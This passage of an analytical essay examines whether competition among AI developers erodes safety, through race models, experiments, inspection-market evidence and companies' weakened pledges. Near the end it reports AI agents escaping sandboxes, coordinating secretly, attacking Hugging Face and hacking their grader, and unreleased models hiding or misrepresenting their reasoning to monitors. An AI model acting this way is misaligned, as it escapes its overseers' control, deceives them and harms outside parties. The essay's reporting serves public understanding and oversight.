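Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race until disaster.
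- Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop immediately or both race forever.
- Above 17%, two willing firms are increasingly likely to stop. At 50%, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4%.

When trust is low, faster news about a rival can make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. At a trust level of about 8%, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each firm would rather wait and check, so neither stops. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response. So it isn't safe to assume that more transparency always helps, though in this example the problem arises only between firms that almost completely distrust each other.

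### How much faster a race might go

Neither of these models gives a realistic speed for the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns numbers to one scenario, in which three labs go through a "takeoff period". This period begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable.

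Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize they are competing for. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff.

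| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

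Giving more computing power to safety also helps less while the labs are racing. If every lab in the table gives 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. It doesn't fall further partly because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising their research share to 75%. Under a common rule, with the same 25% for safety, the chance is 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the White House's September accord, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

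Two forces make the labs race faster than a common rule would allow. One is the *hazard externality*, the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on others. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The other is the contest for the prize. A lab gains by taking the prize from a rival, but the industry gains nothing, since one of the labs will win it anyway.

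Gan compares the forces by asking how much safer one more month of delay must be before a lab accepts it. For a racing lab, the month must reduce the total hazard by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (0.5), and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075). The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, about 8.3% in total. Under a rule common to all the labs, a hazard reduction of only 0.25% is enough to justify the delay. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the 8-point difference, and the contest for the other 7.5.

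The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk and the externality for 35%, but no single split is correct because the two forces multiply each other. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

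These inputs are assumptions, not estimates. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the conclusion that the contest matters is partly built into the model.

No strength of contest produces that result if we assume that a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or that it carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe. The same is true if we assume that a 12-month pause for safety research would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, or that more than about 79% of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than from training stronger ones.

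The 69-month figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect. Gan leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the takeoff, which would presumably give even a cautious industry a reason to move faster. Labs in Gan's model also never adjust their speed in response to each other, so it excludes the threats that support pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Surprisingly, open publication could slow the race. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would affect every lab's speed and danger equally. The labs would then choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

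### Races between governments

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the US and China, but governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile state that is close behind the leader cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, so holding a rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

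Safer technology can also lead states to take more risk. For example, two states might avoid a powerful AI weapon because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and use a weaker version with a 5% chance. If researchers then cut the powerful weapon's risk to 12%, both states might decide that it is safe enough and switch to it, which would raise the risk of each use from 5% to 12%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this effect, called risk compensation, can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work on technologies that states are not yet using.

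Two governments that agree to pause also face the problem of hidden progress, because a secret restart becomes more dangerous the longer the pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same takeoff scenario to study a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. This is longer than its original lag because it has been learning from the leader, and its progress slows as it gets closer and has less left to copy. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After 24 months, the follower would need less than six months to catch up, which gives the leader less time to detect the restart and respond.

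A shorter response time requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. More generally, if computing power keeps growing during a pause, monitoring that is good enough at the beginning may not be two years later.

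## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

The models above show what competitors would do if they followed certain rules, which real people may not follow. Researchers have tested one race model on volunteers and on AI systems. Economists have measured what happens in older industries when a business that is supposed to enforce a safety or pollution standard gets a new rival nearby. None of this evidence comes from frontier developers, so it applies to the AI race only where the conditions are similar.

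### A repeated race between safe and unsafe development

The experiments are based on a game from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps (s > 1). Both earn a little in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If it works unsafely half the time, the probability is p/2.

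These developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than working out the best one. They can always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

Suppose the prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. Two developers share the prize if both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe developers get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both being safe is therefore better for both of them than both being unsafe if 1 > s(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/s.

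Safety needs a higher risk than this to spread by imitation, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the safe strategy earns half the prize or nothing, while the unsafe strategy earns s(1 − p) times the whole prize or half of it. Safety comes out ahead only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

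- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and developers earn more than they would if all were safe.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though all would earn more by being safe.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads.

Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules help only in the middle range of risk and do harm below it. But they count only the developers' earnings, and harm to the public could justify rules at lower risks. The middle range grows as more developers join the race. If the prize is very far off, developers can instead be more cautious than is good for them.

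The game assumes that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe development became much less common in almost all the conditions tested.

### What people did in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played the game online, each in the role of a company. A safe choice moved a player 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

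Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player was safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For a player who was always unsafe, the risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it fell in proportion to the player's share of safe choices.

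Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups, and the choices they had made earlier among six gambles did not predict their choices in the race.

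The rules may partly explain why the higher risk made no difference. In a nine-round race, one unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries a risk of only 10%, and its expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for two safe players who tie. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% therefore hardly changes the temptation to make one unsafe choice.

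The researchers recruited the 10% group later, after seeing the first results. Its members acted unsafely more often, at 64%, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In a regression that adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent had done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

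The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers did not control for whether a player had started with an unsafe move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

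These results deserve less weight than a confirmed prediction would. If a researcher checks twenty unrelated patterns, about one should pass the usual test by luck, so the evidence on falling behind is little more than a hint. The evidence on following an opponent is stronger, but it too weakened (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. The researchers also didn't assign safe and unsafe opponents at random, which a follow-up experiment could do with computer opponents.

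The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. If players do copy each other, this could improve safety as well as reduce it, since a cautious move would encourage caution in return. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need that kind of response to keep pacing.

### What language models did in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

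| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22% and 33% of the time over the first five rounds. Opus almost always chose the unsafe option when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

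GPT-5.4 nano's average is close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, and GPT-5 nano played one of three patterns 95% of the time. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5 nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

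Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, so this is a weak test of the theories about extra competitors.

Instructions also changed how the models played. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that used such models to plan its strategy might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk in its own prompt.

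It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. More capable models may do better. Even so, the study is poor evidence of how people or companies would behave.

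### Car inspectors with more rivals

Some of the best evidence on competition and compliance comes from garages that test car emissions. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete on it. But most stations also did repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

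Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that is about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival had roughly three times this effect.

Two comparisons make it unlikely that cleaner cars in crowded areas explain the effect. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby. The effect also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults, but this also resets some sensors the test relies on. The rules allowed two reset sensors on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones.

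This suggests that a hard-to-fake test can protect a standard even under intense competition. In 2010 the state audited every station at least once and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but this ordinary enforcement was not enough.

Sweden tried to remove the incentive for lenient car inspections by barring inspection stations from selling repairs and letting them set their own prices. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, examined 22.5 million Swedish inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that stations with more competition still passed more cars. They used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of competition from other differences between places.

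Competition made inspections less strict but also more convenient. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, Habte (2018) found that Swedish stations with more local rivals stayed open longer and were more likely to open at weekends.

Inspection stations are more like outside auditors of AI than AI developers. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that fails a model risks losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

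### When competition makes an industry safer

Competition tends to improve what customers can see and want. Drivers can compare opening hours, and most would rather pass than have a strict test. Patients want good treatment but often can't judge it. Habte cites a 2014 study by Chou and colleagues, which found that publishing data on the quality of care gives hospitals a reason to improve, and a stronger one where competition is more intense. But hospitals also compete in ways that patients don't see. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Snyder, which found that competition led liver transplant centres to exaggerate how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list.

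Customers can notice when an AI model writes bad code or invents facts, so competition probably encourages developers to fix these faults. Customers can't easily tell whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone make a weapon. Published test results could help them judge, if developers can't manipulate the results.

It also matters who is harmed. A driver whose polluting car passes inspection saves the cost of a repair, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust, so neither the driver nor the station has a selfish reason to object. In the race experiment, only the unsafe player could suffer a setback, yet people chose unsafe development more than half the time. When the prize is large, the risk of being harmed themselves may not be enough to make people careful.

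Companies can learn from a failure only if it happens early and they can survive and reverse it. The studies here provide the least evidence on this. In the experiment, the setback came after the last choice, and each pair raced only once, so nobody could learn from it. Car exhaust damages health slowly, and no one can trace a child's asthma to a particular garage. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, was quick and obvious, and it delayed OpenAI's own work, so a developer could become more careful after a failure like that.

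## What AI companies spend on safety and how their standards have changed

No frontier developer appears to publish regular figures for its safety spending, so outsiders can't check directly whether competition has reduced it. They have better evidence about how long companies test their models, when they publish safety reports, and what they promise to do if a model looks dangerous. Several companies have loosened their promises since 2023, and some have named their rivals as a reason.

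### Estimates of safety spending

Even detailed accounts of AI companies' spending don't list safety separately. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers with enough public data: Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its categories are computing power for research and development, other computing power, staff, and everything else. Safety work could fall under any of them. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number.

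Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are rough. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated in March that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. She described the investment in safety roles as close to a rounding error compared with the money going into more powerful models. A headcount leaves out the chips that safety researchers use. It also depends on who counts as a safety worker, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also be making it more useful to customers.

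Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other topics. This measures what companies publish, which may differ a lot from what they pay for. A short blog post counts as much as a year-long project, and a company has less reason to hide safety research than a discovery that would help its rivals. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of all AI publications were about safety. They wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

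A company can spend more on safety even as safety's share of its budget falls. Suppose it spends 10% of a $2 billion research budget on safety, and a few years later spends 4% of a $20 billion budget. Its safety spending has risen from $200 million to $800 million. Whether the company has become more careful depends on how fast the safety work it needs to do has grown. Designing a good test for a dangerous ability costs about the same however many customers a company has, but monitoring gets more expensive as models do more. This summer, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity for signs that they had reached the internet without permission (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

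Any underinvestment in safety at Anthropic is unlikely to be due to a lack of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. If safety researchers at a company this rich lack resources, the shortage is more likely to be of chips, skilled colleagues or time than of money.

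### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Outsiders could, in principle, have checked whether it kept this promise. Because the promise covered only chips OpenAI had already secured, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more.

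OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

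The case shows that a public promise did not protect safety researchers' computing power. The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker. OpenAI never said that it withheld the chips because of a rival. Leike blamed the company's focus on products, and a company with no competitors might also prefer to use its chips to serve paying customers. The team had also lost influence because Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023.

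### Shorter tests and late safety reports

People inside the companies have linked testing time to competition more directly. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that employees had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models.

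The *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with the tests and reported that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Even if that is true, the change may not be safe, because automated tests can check quickly for dangers researchers already know about, but people need time to find dangers nobody has written a test for.

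More time would not solve every problem with testing. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, although a longer testing period might have let it build more. It still judged, partly from information Anthropic supplied, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

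Companies have also released models before publishing safety reports on them:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. It described the earlier release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August.
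- The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It published a safety assessment in September, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

None of these companies blamed a rival for the delay. Critics infer that they were rushing to keep up, and the short gaps between competing releases fit that explanation. But a safety report earns no money, so a company might neglect it even without competitors. A late report also doesn't prove that the tests were late. The main problem with a late report is that customers and outside researchers can't judge the model when they start using it.

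### Promises that depend on what rivals do

AI companies' clearest statements about competition are in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

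Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. In its own 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a Meta model could pass more easily if a rival had already released one with the same dangerous ability.

These clauses make some sense for misuse. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, locking down a second one prevents fewer attacks. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because if a rival is running a model that might escape, running another one adds to the danger. The clauses also let each company judge its rivals' safeguards, so two companies that underestimate each other's precautions could each justify weakening their own.

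Anthropic went further in 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not provide certain protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections that each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide them. By October 2024, the policy already included an exception under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

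Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

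The new policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to *Time*, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which only a team with a lead can take precautions without losing the race. Rivals keep their best models secret, so a company that wants to continue development can usually argue that it may not be ahead.

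Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises to disclose more: a public plan for safety work, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviews of those reports. It kept revising the rules and had reached version 3.4 by July 8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop chemical and biological weapons.

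*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz) reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited shortcomings it had found in the policy over two years. Competition was therefore one of several reasons, but probably a necessary one. Without rivals, a pause would have cost Anthropic some revenue and delayed its research, but it could not have let a less careful company take the lead, which is the danger Anthropic used to justify the change.

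A company may also prefer to blame its competitors because that sounds better than admitting that it wants profit. But whatever the motives of Anthropic's leaders, the policy now makes some of the company's precautions depend on its position in the race.

### How outsiders rate the companies

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, and they graded each company from A to F in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for safety frameworks and "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

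| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Four companies' overall grades fell, and only Meta's rose. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. These pledges were central to the companies' safety frameworks, which had become more detailed as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

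The three Chinese companies had not published safety frameworks, so they had no public pledges to weaken. The reviewers thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and criticised the companies for leaving the government to deal with extreme risks. They credited Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese companies and building some safety research into its products. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Mistral, a European company, scored worst, which suggests that carelessness isn't mainly a Chinese or American problem.

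These grades measure published evidence better than actual safety. The institute could not verify the companies' statements, and only five of the nine answered its survey, which included questions about safety teams. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pressed for strong action on catastrophic risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers choose the safeguards. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the summer's most serious incidents.

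In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models as of July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

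After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, the METR reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing from it.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. On October 15 it announced that six people from METR would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them computers and office space and waived any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

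Even reviewers with better access could not tell the public everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from the public report, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company thus gave competition as a reason to limit what the public can learn about risk. The concern is plausible, because publishing a method for faster AI research could speed up the race.

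An assessment reported in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

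### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI failed to contain its own models this summer, when AI agents it was running broke into Hugging Face. It was running thousands of agents on computers that should have had no internet access, but many escaped and began to coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents organised on an unauthorised shared message board.

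An unsigned explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, summarises records from 1,206 of the agents. About 700 showed evidence of taking part in the attack. In at least twenty records, an agent asked itself whether it should join the attack or other cheating or hacking, and in three an agent considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to do so.

The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei thinks that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. He argues that the incident should not be treated as one company's failure.

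Anthropic also had four less severe incidents. It says an outside partner had misconfigured its cybersecurity tests, so models could reach real systems while treating them as simulated. Anthropic found three cases in July. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Its first search had missed some of the records, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The later search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

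Any direct link between the race and these failures is an inference. METR investigated what the agents did and why, and did not show that OpenAI skipped a safeguard to beat a competitor. A company without rivals could also misconfigure a test or train agents that cheat. A slower company might have monitored its agents well enough to stop the attack sooner, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

The response is easier to document, and it shows that a race doesn't always prevent caution. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. In September, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. *What the Past Tumultuous Week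 in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) warns that competition, money and politics also influence such announcements. Stopping training for two weeks slows a company down, but two weeks is a short time when the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind.

### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic gave up a commercial opportunity at the beginning of the current race. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Holding Claude back didn't prevent the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic said then that it had become willing to release Claude partly because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

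In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed more time for safety tests. A company can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so it has a particularly strong reason to wait. OpenAI released the model in August.

In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to an early version of Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers judged several models of this period too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. The companies resisted commercial pressure, perhaps because misuse would have been quick, visible and embarrassing for them.

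Anthropic's legal structure should also make restraint easier. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. But the filing also gives investors reasons to expect fast development. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

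### Warnings from employees

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he believed the companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

Coxon wrote that Anthropic's leaders understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that no company could safely build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI follow human intentions, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He considered the risk from current models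 low, and thought that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI that surpasses humans.

Joe Benton wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) two weeks after leaving the team, when he was about to join METR. He argues that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He also thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

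Coxon and Benton knew the companies from the inside, and their account matches what Anthropic wrote when it dropped its promise to pause. But neither gave figures for safety budgets, and people who resign over safety are not a random sample of employees. Their testimony is good evidence that some staff feel trapped in a race, but it doesn't show how much more their employers would spend on safety without one.

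A larger group spoke anonymously in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

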